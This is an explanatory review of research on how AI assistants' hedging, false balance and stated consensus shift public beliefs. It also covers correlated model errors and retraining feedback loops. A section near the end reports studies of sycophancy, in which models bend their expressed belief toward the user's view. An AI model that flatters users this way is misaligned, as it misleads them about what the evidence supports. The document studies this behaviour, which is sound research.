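| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
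|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Raising the federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

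Every participant saw the percentages for their statement. Some also read two short comments, which they knew came from one economist who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed. Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Based on the percentages in the table, two randomly chosen members would share an opinion about 87% of the time on the carbon tax (0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02²) and about 35% of the time on the minimum wage.

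The two comments contained no new information about how many experts were on each side, but they made the panel seem more divided. This effect was large for the two statements with strong agreement and almost absent for the other two. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on the first two statements to guide government policy. The comments clearly lowered the overall rating of agreement, but their effect on the prediction about 20 economists was weaker and not statistically significant. People may resist the distortion better when a question makes them think in numbers.

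In three further experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review. When they also read an excerpt from the best and the worst review, they were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest in the first two experiments (0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations). In the third, participants had to rate each excerpt, so that they would read it carefully, and the effect rose to 0.59.

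Koehler offers several explanations. People may not take into account that someone chose the dissenting comment because it dissents. Seeing two positions may also lead them to imagine two camps and move their estimates towards an even split. Or any conflict may make them feel less certain.

The experiments did not cover climate change or vaccines, where many people already have firm opinions, and they measured people's views of the experts rather than of the issue itself. But they suggest that when nearly all experts agree, an assistant conveys the agreement more accurately by giving the count alone, as Koehler did for the comparison group, than by adding a paragraph for each side. The order of the paragraphs may also matter. People were more willing to base policy on the panel's view when the comment from the economist who agreed came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.87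 when it came second), although order did not affect how much agreement they perceived.

A statement of the consensus still helps people who have already heard the dissenting view. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which such a statement reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's results are compatible with this, because a count can reduce the distortion without removing it. Gustafson and Rice also describe two climate experiments from 2017 in which *inoculation*, an advance warning about misleading arguments, eliminated the effect of reported disagreement on how sure scientists seemed.

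However, some people react badly to evidence of consensus. In a 2014 experiment that Gustafson and Rice review, researchers told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Higher figures increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion.

### Ranges, vague words and trust

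Assistants usually hedge with words rather than numbers, which affects how readers react. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text that gave the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

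The researchers combined the results of this experiment and three similar ones. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, from people who saw the figure alone.

| Outcome | Range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The verbal statement reduced trust more than the range did on both measures. Part of this difference is reasonable, because the range indicated that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while "somewhat higher or lower" gave no limit.

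Readers were not very sensitive to the amount of uncertainty, though. In the second experiment, replacing "slightly higher or lower" with "a lot higher or lower" did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did doubling or halving the range. This may be a problem mainly with unfamiliar statistics, since readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study did distinguish between an AI that was "somewhat sure" and one that was "not sure". But the result suggests that an assistant may convey that there is doubt more easily than how much there is. Very mild hedges can fail to convey any doubt. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a figure made no detectable difference to how uncertain it seemed.

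The last experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of a story about the British labour market, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. This is good evidence that a news organisation can publish a narrow range without losing its readers' trust, although readers who dislike such stories may have skipped the survey.

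*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experimental studies and similarly found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with null results in 23 of the studies. Fear of losing trust is therefore a poor general reason for scientists to hide uncertainty.

The evidence conflicts on whether readers' existing opinions affect how they respond to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested a divisive subject, migration to the United Kingdom, and found that people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. Dries, McDowell and colleagues hypothesised that uncertainty reduces trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. The title of their 2025 paper, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends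 on belief–evidence consistency*, indicates that the effect does depend on whether the evidence matches people's beliefs. The hypothesised pattern would fit the idea, raised earlier for AI answers, that hedges weaken belief mainly among people who already agree.

Who expresses the doubt also matters. Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises a 2022 study by Ratcliff and Wicke in which researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty in their own work, but people trusted their research less when outside scientists raised it. An assistant nearly always describes other people's research, so its caveats may sound more like an outsider's criticism than a researcher's candour. It could reduce this problem by attributing a caveat to the researchers who stated it.

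Readers may also assume that evidence of uncertain quality is poor. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who were told that the quality of the evidence was uncertain trusted the information about as little as people who were told that the quality was low. If an assistant says "the quality of the evidence is uncertain" when it has not assessed the studies, it could therefore make sound research look weak.

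### When experts don't know how something works

People can also lose confidence in a claim because of doubt about a different question, such as how or why it is true. In *Varieties of Ignorance*, Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022) asked 1,004 Americans to name a scientific or religious belief they held without knowing how or why it was true. Their answers included that exercise keeps you healthy and that Christ will return to earth. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 1 to 7, then imagined a trusted expert who shared it. When asked how and why the belief was true, the expert answered either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". Participants then rated their confidence again.

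*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports the average changes and compares the original data with the responses of language models.

| Type of belief | Average confidence at first | Change after "unknown" | Change after "mystery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 5.93 | −1.00 | −1.13 |
| Religious | 5.39 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

Participants became less sure of the belief, especially if it was scientific, even though the expert never doubted it. The difference between "unknown" and "mystery" was not statistically significant. Davoodi and Lombrozo suggest that people expect science to explain things, whereas religious beliefs also serve other purposes, such as community and comfort, and so depend less on explanation.

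Participants also thought experts more likely to know the answers to scientific questions, so an expert's ignorance would have surprised them more. This explained part of the difference between the two kinds of belief, but a significant difference of 0.25 points remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Scientific beliefs also started higher, which left them more room to fall. Also, no group of participants rated their confidence twice without hearing from an expert, so some of the drop may have come from answering the same question again. Guan ran that check on three language models, and their ratings barely changed without the expert, but people may behave differently.

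If the effect is real, an assistant can weaken a user's well-supported belief by accurately noting uncertainty about a related question. For example, a user who asks whether humans evolved from earlier primates may also read that scientists don't know exactly how life began. That gap in knowledge isn't evidence against human evolution, but reading about it could still make the user less sure that humans evolved. An assistant could guard against this by stating which part of its answer is uncertain and which is not.

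Guan's results suggest that testing answers on simulated readers would be an unreliable way for companies to find such problems. When six models answered as the original participants, their confidence ratings for scientific beliefs fell roughly as much as people's did. But their ratings for religious beliefs hardly changed after "It's a mystery", with average changes between −0.25 and +0.09.

### Audits of assistants' answers

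Few audits of false balance in AI models appear to have been published. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, writes that no one had systematically measured it across several models, and does so for climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The study collected 135,000 answers from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some prompts asked about an established fact and others asserted a common myth, and the user's tone was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

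Cheon tested whether a sceptical user would push the models into false balance and found no sign of it. An AI judge gave the answers false-balance scores close to the minimum whatever the user's attitude. Cheon also counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as many with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral's count barely changed.

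The results are also weak evidence against the prediction, based on Michael and colleagues' calibration tests, that assistants hedge too much on questions experts consider settled. The evidence is weak because a model can hedge too much without presenting two sides.

Cheon also found weaknesses. On vaccines, Llama's corrections of myths contained slightly fewer assertions of the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, the opposite of its behaviour on climate change. In climate conversations that grew more sceptical over five turns, Llama became firmer in correcting myths (by 0.50 points) but less firm in stating facts (by 0.38 points). Its average firmness hardly changed, so an audit reporting only the average would have missed both shifts.

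The three models are much smaller and older than those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Counting phrases is also a crude way to measure what an answer conveys, because a reader might see division among experts even in an answer that contains few of the expected phrases. In a better audit, researchers would show ordinary people the main assistants' answers, ask them to estimate what share of experts accept the claim, and compare those estimates with surveys of the experts.

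### How far the comparison with newspapers holds

Unlike a newspaper article, an assistant can answer follow-up questions. Someone who reads that "some scientists" accept a claim can ask how many do, and whether the others work in the relevant field. Many of the chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's news survey had asked follow-up questions. But readers have to notice that "some scientists" is vague before they can ask about it, and in the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, hedges only slightly increased requests for evidence.

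An assistant also has no deadline and no professional rule that it must quote both sides, so it can state the degree of consensus from the start. This works best where someone has surveyed the experts, as with the economists in Koehler's study. For many contested questions no such survey exists, and the assistant would have to estimate the level of agreement from what experts have written. A wrong estimate given as an exact figure, such as "90% of researchers", could mislead people more than "most researchers" would.

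In other ways, assistants may mislead people more easily than newspapers do. A newspaper usually names the people it quotes, so readers can consider their credentials and who pays them. An assistant that writes "critics argue" may not say whether the critics are leading researchers or a lobby group. People also consult the same assistant about many subjects, so repeated two-sided answers could lead them to think that experts seldom agree about anything. In Koehler's third film experiment, participants who read opposing reviews of ten films rated agreement among the critics at 2.53, while those who saw only the counts rated it at 3.63. The question asked about the reviews in general, so some of those who read the reviews may have been describing only the excerpts they had seen.

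Newspapers also differ from one another, so a reader who finds a story too cautious can buy a paper with a different editorial line, but the choice is limited because reporters at rival papers learn the same professional norms. Boykoff and Boykoff combined the results for their four newspapers, so their main figures cannot show whether some avoided false balance. Competing AI companies also use similar training methods, so a reader who switches assistants may get another two-sided answer.

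## How individual shifts add up across a public

When one person's belief moves by a few points, it hardly matters, but a widely used assistant can move millions of people in the same direction. The simple model from earlier, in which a user goes a fraction w of the way from their own estimate to the confidence an answer conveys, extends easily to a whole public. Let u be the share of the public that asks an assistant about a claim, c the confidence the assistant conveys, and b the users' average estimate beforehand. If everyone else's beliefs stay the same:

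change in the public's average = u × w × (c − b)

Suppose the evidence warrants 90% confidence in a claim, but users and non-users both think it 60% likely on average. Suppose also that 40% of the public asks an assistant and that w is 0.3. These inputs are invented. The table shows the results for three assistants.

| Assistant conveys | Users' average afterwards | Public's average afterwards | Variance of users' estimates, compared with before |
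|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| 90% | 69% | 63.6% | 49% |
| 99% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 49% |

*Variance* measures how widely opinions are spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. It falls by the same amount in every row because all users move 30% of the way towards a single point. Each user keeps 70% of their distance from the mean, so the variance falls to 0.7², or 49%, of its original value.

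The assistant that conveys 60% is over-hedging. Users who started at 90% fall to 81%, while those who started at 30% rise to 39%. The average stays the same, so it doesn't show that the hedging made the best-informed users less sure.

The assistant that conveys 99% under-hedges by 9 points, which adds only about 1 point to the public's average. This brings the average closer to the warranted 90%, but only because the public started far too low. If the evidence warranted 60%, the public's average would have been right at the start, and the two more confident assistants would leave it 3.6 and 4.7 points too high.

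A w of 0.3 is probably low for an immediate effect. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, plain answers moved participants by 15.6 points on average. With c at 90%, users would have to start at 38% to move that far, and most participants probably started higher. But nobody knows how much of the shift lasts. A u of 0.4 is also high for most political questions. In the British survey, about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look into political issues or current affairs. With u at 0.13, the 90% answer would raise the public's average by 1.2 points.

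### Small shifts near a threshold

A small change in the average can change many people's behaviour if they are close to the point at which they would act. Suppose that estimates in the example follow a bell curve around 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. (About 2% of such a curve lies above 100%, which makes little difference here.)

| Assistant conveys | Share of the public above 50% | Share of the public above 80% |
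|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 69% | 16% |
| 60% | 72% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 18% |
| 99% | 79% | 21% |

The over-hedging assistant raises the number of people who lean towards the claim but lowers the number who are fairly sure of it. A yes-or-no poll would show growing support, even though fewer parents would be sure enough to take away a child's phone.

The effect is largest when many people's estimates are close to the threshold. If everyone's estimate rose by one percentage point, nearly 2% of this public would cross a threshold at 60%, which could turn a tied referendum into a win by 52% to 48%. Fewer than 0.5% would cross a threshold at 95%. Few votes depend on a single claim, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

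### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser. The advisers' stated confidence is typically wrong by 20 points, independently and in random directions. The average of these million errors is typically about 20/√1,000,000, or 0.02 points. If the same people all ask one assistant that overstates its confidence by 9 points, the average error is 9 points, and would still be 9 points with a billion users.

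Most real cases fall between these two. If k sources have errors with the same variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of the k errors has the same variance as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of sources = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of sources is k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many sources there are. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are together worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that this puts surprisingly low limits on the precision of their combined information.

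For the three older assistants Spiro tested, r was 0.77, so they count as 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2 independent sources. Spiro gives about 1.3, but the formula yields that only for an unlimited number of such assistants. As explained earlier, Spiro's way of measuring errors makes a high correlation hard to avoid, so 1.2 is probably too low.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) avoided this problem by recording only whether each model was right. The researchers asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from several companies did little to reduce these shared errors, which correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies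 and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied randomly between answers. The shared part made up about 91% of the variance for a typical model. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7%, whereas independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. In much the same way, when many users ask one assistant the same question, the differences between the replies cancel out but their shared error remains.

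| Sources | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Three older assistants, forecasting (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Three leading models from 2026, judging responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Six models, finance and insurance questions (Sánchez) | 0.21 to 0.43 | 1.9 to 2.9 of 6 |
| Thirty answers from one open model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.1 of 30 |

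The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, and none involved contested public questions. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be; one excellent source can be more useful than five poor ones.

### Majorities and crowds

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that every voter must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and that voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each of 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct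 answer, so it is more relevant to the effects of the minimum wage than to the morality of abortion.

A later version of the model adds an opinion leader whom each voter copies with probability q. Suppose the leader is an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and voters who don't copy it rely on their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, a share of 0.6 × (1 − q) of a very large electorate still votes correctly. That share is less than half if more than one voter in six copies the assistant. The electorate, which was almost always right without the assistant, is then right only 80% of the time, even though each person who copies the assistant is more likely to be right than before.

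But voters' errors were not independent even before AI assistants existed, so real electorates never had near-perfect accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never influence one another may still make the same mistake if they saw the same misleading evidence. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range that Spiro cites for people, even a million of them count as only five independent ones. In a more realistic version of the theorem, whether a very large group is right depends on whether the evidence its members share points the right way. If news coverage misleads most voters on 30% of questions and an assistant would do so on 20%, the electorate would do better with the assistant.

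The effect on public belief also depends on how widely people share a source. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a large society can still reach the correct answer, with a suitable voting rule, if the average covariance between its voters becomes small as the population grows. Patients who follow thousands of different doctors could satisfy this condition, but a public in which a fixed proportion follows one assistant could not, because adding more people would not dilute the assistant's influence.

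The *wisdom of crowds* is the tendency of a group's average estimate to be more accurate than most of its members' estimates. Experiments on this effect show what happens when opinions converge. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some students saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and others saw neither.

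Students' estimates converged when they learned about other people's answers, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the group a less reliable guide for anyone consulting it. The students nevertheless became more confident. These effects were weaker for easier questions and for students who were surer of their answers. Users of an assistant do not usually see one another's estimates, so they may not gain confidence in the same way, but their opinions also converge.

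Lorenz and colleagues explain the loss of diversity with an identity:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, individual error is each person's squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the group's estimates. In the invented example, with the warranted 90% in place of the truth, users start with a collective error of 30², or 900, and a diversity of 20², or 400, which add up to an average individual error of 1,300. After an answer that conveys 60%, diversity falls to 196 and average individual error to 1,096, but collective error is still 900. The typical user is closer to the warranted level, but the group's average has not moved.

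Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar conflict under the name *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on the same list, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hire worse people overall than if both had used their own evaluators.

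The analogy with belief is incomplete because people don't compete for beliefs the way firms compete for candidates. As in hiring, though, a source can be the best choice for each person and still make the group less accurate. The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of algorithmic monoculture.

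### When one shared source does better

Diversity helps a group by cancelling errors, and an accurate source leaves fewer errors to cancel. In the first example, the assistant that conveyed 90% halved the variance of users' opinions and also brought the public closer to the evidence. If users and non-users start with the same average, the general rule is:

public's error afterwards = (1 − uw) × public's error before + uw × assistant's error

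Overestimates count as positive errors and underestimates as negative. With uw at 0.12 and a public average that is 30 points too low, any answer that conveys more than 60% confidence improves the average, even if the answer is overconfident. If the average is already right, any error in the assistant's confidence makes it worse. Assistants are likely to improve public belief most on questions such as vaccine safety, where experts agree but many people are doubtful. They are more likely to do harm on open questions such as the minimum wage, where the public's average may already be about right.

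In several studies, the accuracy of the models mattered more than their diversity. When Hossain and colleagues combined 11 leading and smaller models, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that no mixture of models beat the most accurate one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote missed some of these because the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

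These comparisons are between models, and a human crowd may add knowledge that no model has. In Spiro's data, the forecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.084, about half the 0.161 scored by the best of three models (lower is better). The forecasters were unusually skilled and the models are now old, but if the forecasters had all adopted one model's forecasts, they would have lost accuracy as well as diversity.

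### What the averaging model assumes

The model gives every user the same w, but people with firmer beliefs moved less in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. If that also holds outside the laboratory, opinions will converge less than the model predicts, and most of the movement will be among people near the middle. Emphatic wording may also lower w. A fall from 0.3 to 0.23 would cancel the extra effect of conveying 99% confidence instead of 90%.

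The model also assumes that nobody moves away from the assistant's answer. If a fifth of users instead react against it, with a w of −0.1, while the rest have a w of 0.4, the average w is still 0.3 and the average belief changes as before. But after an answer conveying 90%, the variance of users' estimates falls only to 62% of its former value, because the users who react against the answer end up further from the others.

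Other sources could undo much of the effect. If the users who reached 69% then read a newspaper that conveyed 40%, and gave it the same weight as the assistant's answer, their average would fall to 60.3%. If users instead received three identical answers from the assistant, each conveying 90%, their average would rise to about 80% and the variance would fall to 12% of its original value. The true effect of repetition is probably much smaller, since the second and third answers contain no new evidence and sensible users would give them less weight.

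The model also assumes that every user gets the same answer. Random differences between answers hardly matter. If the conveyed confidence varied between users with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average shift would be the same and the variance would fall to 54% instead of 49%. Differences matter more when they depend on who is asking. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions in which language models played both the people and the assistant. Tailoring answers to a person's profile increased the assistant's influence when the assistant agreed or disagreed with that person, but not when it was neutral. They present their results as hypotheses to test, because simulated people may not react like real ones.

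### Answers that bend towards the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. For belief, it means that the assistant bends its answer towards the user's own view. Suppose that it would otherwise convey a confidence of c, but moves a fraction s of the way from c to the user's estimate. The user's belief then changes by:

w × (1 − s) × (c − user's estimate)

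Sycophancy therefore has the same effect as a smaller w. The table continues the example of an assistant that would otherwise convey 90%.

| Sycophancy (s) | Public's average afterwards | Variance of users' estimates, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.6% | 49% |
| 0.28 | 62.6% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 61.8% | 72% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% |

At the bottom of the table, the assistant repeats each user's view, so nobody's belief changes and opinions don't converge at all.

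The second row roughly matches the most sycophantic leading model in a recent test. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) gave 18 models differently worded questions about 349 claims, some implying that the user believed the claim and others that the user doubted it. Other language models estimated how much belief each question and answer expressed. A score of 28 means that a model's expressed belief moved 28% as far as the user's, measured in log odds. In conversation, the leading models scored between about 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai). On the claim that daily social media use substantially raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores, the expressed belief of Gemini 3.7 Flash moved 38% as far as the user's.

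All the models were more sycophantic when users gave them a task instead of asking a question, and the leading models scored between 17 and 70 on tasks. Someone who asks for a leaflet on the harms of social media may therefore get a more one-sided answer than someone who asks whether it is harmful. The scores also depended on which model wrote the test questions, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the exact figures.

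In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophancy pushes people's choices further apart. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or rating a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push those choices further apart.

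Without the chatbot, the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot closed about 21% of that difference. In the averaging model, the share closed equals w × (1 − s). When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, 77% of its considerations supported the participant, and it closed only about 3% of the difference, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy thus removed the convergence without polarising people. As well as bringing the groups closer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate on tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. However, the study measured choices immediately after short conversations, and few of its tasks were about contested public questions.

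An assistant could polarise people if it expressed the user's view more strongly than the user does. Suppose it doubles each user's distance from 50%, so that someone at 60% reads an answer conveying 70% and someone at 40% reads one conveying 30%. With w at 0.3, everyone becomes more confident in the side they already favoured, and the variance of users' estimates rises by 69%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in individual users. Their confidence in a hypothesis rose when an AI chose its information to fit that hypothesis, but they came no closer to the truth.

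Sycophancy also makes users' errors less alike, because people who started with different mistakes keep more of them. More of these errors then cancel out when people vote or when pollsters average their answers. But the most mistaken users are worse off, because a sycophantic assistant corrects them less than one that gives everyone the same answer.

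## What happens when people talk and assistants retrain

People who ask an assistant about the minimum wage may repeat its answer to friends or post it online, and companies train later assistants partly on what people write. This cycle is the *retraining loop*. The simple averaging model holds everyone else's beliefs fixed, so it leaves this loop out. One answer can look like several independent ones after people repeat it, and when companies then retrain the assistant on what people wrote, the effects of its own earlier answers look like new evidence.

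### One answer counted several times

Suppose that five friends tell Maria that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. In the earlier example, an assistant's "yes" tripled the odds of a claim, which raised its probability from 50% to 75%. If each friend had reached the answer independently and was as reliable as the assistant, their answers would triple the odds five times and raise the probability to 99.6%. But if all five got their answer from the same assistant, Maria has only one piece of evidence, and the probability should still be 75%.

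DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for repetition in what people hear *persuasion bias*. In their model, a person's influence on a group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. The bias also makes people's opinions on many issues converge to a single left-right spectrum.

The model builds on *DeGroot learning*, in which people repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' beliefs:

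p(t + 1) = T p(t)

Here p(t) lists everyone's beliefs in round t, and each row of T lists the weights one person gives to everyone's beliefs, with each row adding up to 1. If information can travel between any two people, directly or through others, their beliefs normally converge on one value, the *consensus*. Averaging once is sensible, but in later rounds people mistakenly treat a neighbour's updated belief as new information, even though it reflects views they have already heard, including their own.

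Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested persuasion bias in groups of four. Each participant received a noisy clue about an unknown number, then shared estimates through a fixed network for 16 rounds and earned more for being accurate. In one network, the first person's estimates reached all three others, but the second person's reached only one. The clues were equally reliable, so each should have counted for 25% of the final estimate. Persuasion bias predicted weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% for the first to fourth person, and the actual weights came close once participants had some practice. The third and fourth people each reached two others, but the fourth had more influence because one of those two was the first person, whose estimates reached everyone.

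An earlier experiment by Corazzini and colleagues found that the most influential people were those who listened to the most others. When Brandts and colleagues applied their own procedure to the same network, persuasion bias again explained the results better.

Their participants could see a diagram of the network throughout but still did not fully correct for repetition. Maria would find this harder because she may not know that her friends asked an assistant. Mass media create the same problem. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who read the same biased newspaper, discuss the news on social media and overlook how much their information overlaps.

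Language models can also treat repetition as new evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to estimate probabilities from reports, then added eight reports that only passed on an earlier observation. The prompts made this clear, but the models' estimates still moved by an average of 1.0 to 1.1 in log odds, enough to turn 50% into about 74%. Training that penalised such changes reduced them by about 90%. But ordinary text rarely states where each claim came from, so a company would have to work that out before using this training.

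### An assistant that learns from the people it advises

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to DeGroot learning. Each person starts with one equally reliable piece of information about an unknown quantity, and nobody receives any evidence after that. People then listen to one another and to the AI, which retrains on their beliefs:

p_i(t + 1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t)

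a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i α_i p_i(t)

In the first equation, p_i is person i's belief, a is the AI's output and β_i is the person's reliance on the AI. In the second, the α_i are the *training weights*, which add up to 1 and set how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's training. They may differ, for example because some groups write more online. The persistence parameter ρ is the share of the AI's previous output that survives each round of retraining, so a high ρ means slow retraining.

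The best estimate from the available information is the plain average of the starting beliefs. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the consensus people eventually reach.

In a small invented example, one person thinks a claim is 0.9 likely and another thinks it is 0.5 likely, and each gives the other's view the same weight as their own. The AI's training weights are 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, both people's reliance on the AI is 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. In the first round, the people average their two views, and the AI produces its first output, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. They start taking the AI's output into account in the second round.

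| Round | Each person's belief | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 and 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| Long run | 0.734 | 0.734 |

Without the AI, the two people would have stayed at 0.700, which is also the best estimate. With it, they settle at about 0.734, a learning gap of 3.4 points. The first person's starting belief ends up with 59% of the influence, although neither person favoured it. Equal training weights would have left no gap.

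This case shows the effect of training weights and is not evidence for slow retraining. If ρ were 0.9, the consensus would be 0.78, which is further from the best estimate, because the AI's skewed first output would persist for longer.

### How fast to retrain, and on whom

The paper's result about speed addresses a different question, whether a developer can choose training weights that are sure to help without knowing exactly how a society is connected. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. The majority in such a society has too much influence even without an AI. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups, the majority's starting beliefs have 78% of the influence on the consensus according to the paper's equations, when 67% would be proportionate.

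The developer needs training weights that narrow the learning gap at every level of segregation within some range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of weights does this when the speed of retraining, ρ, is below a threshold, and that essentially none does when ρ is above it. An AI that retrains quickly stays close to people's current beliefs, which already overrepresent the majority, and feeds them back to everyone.

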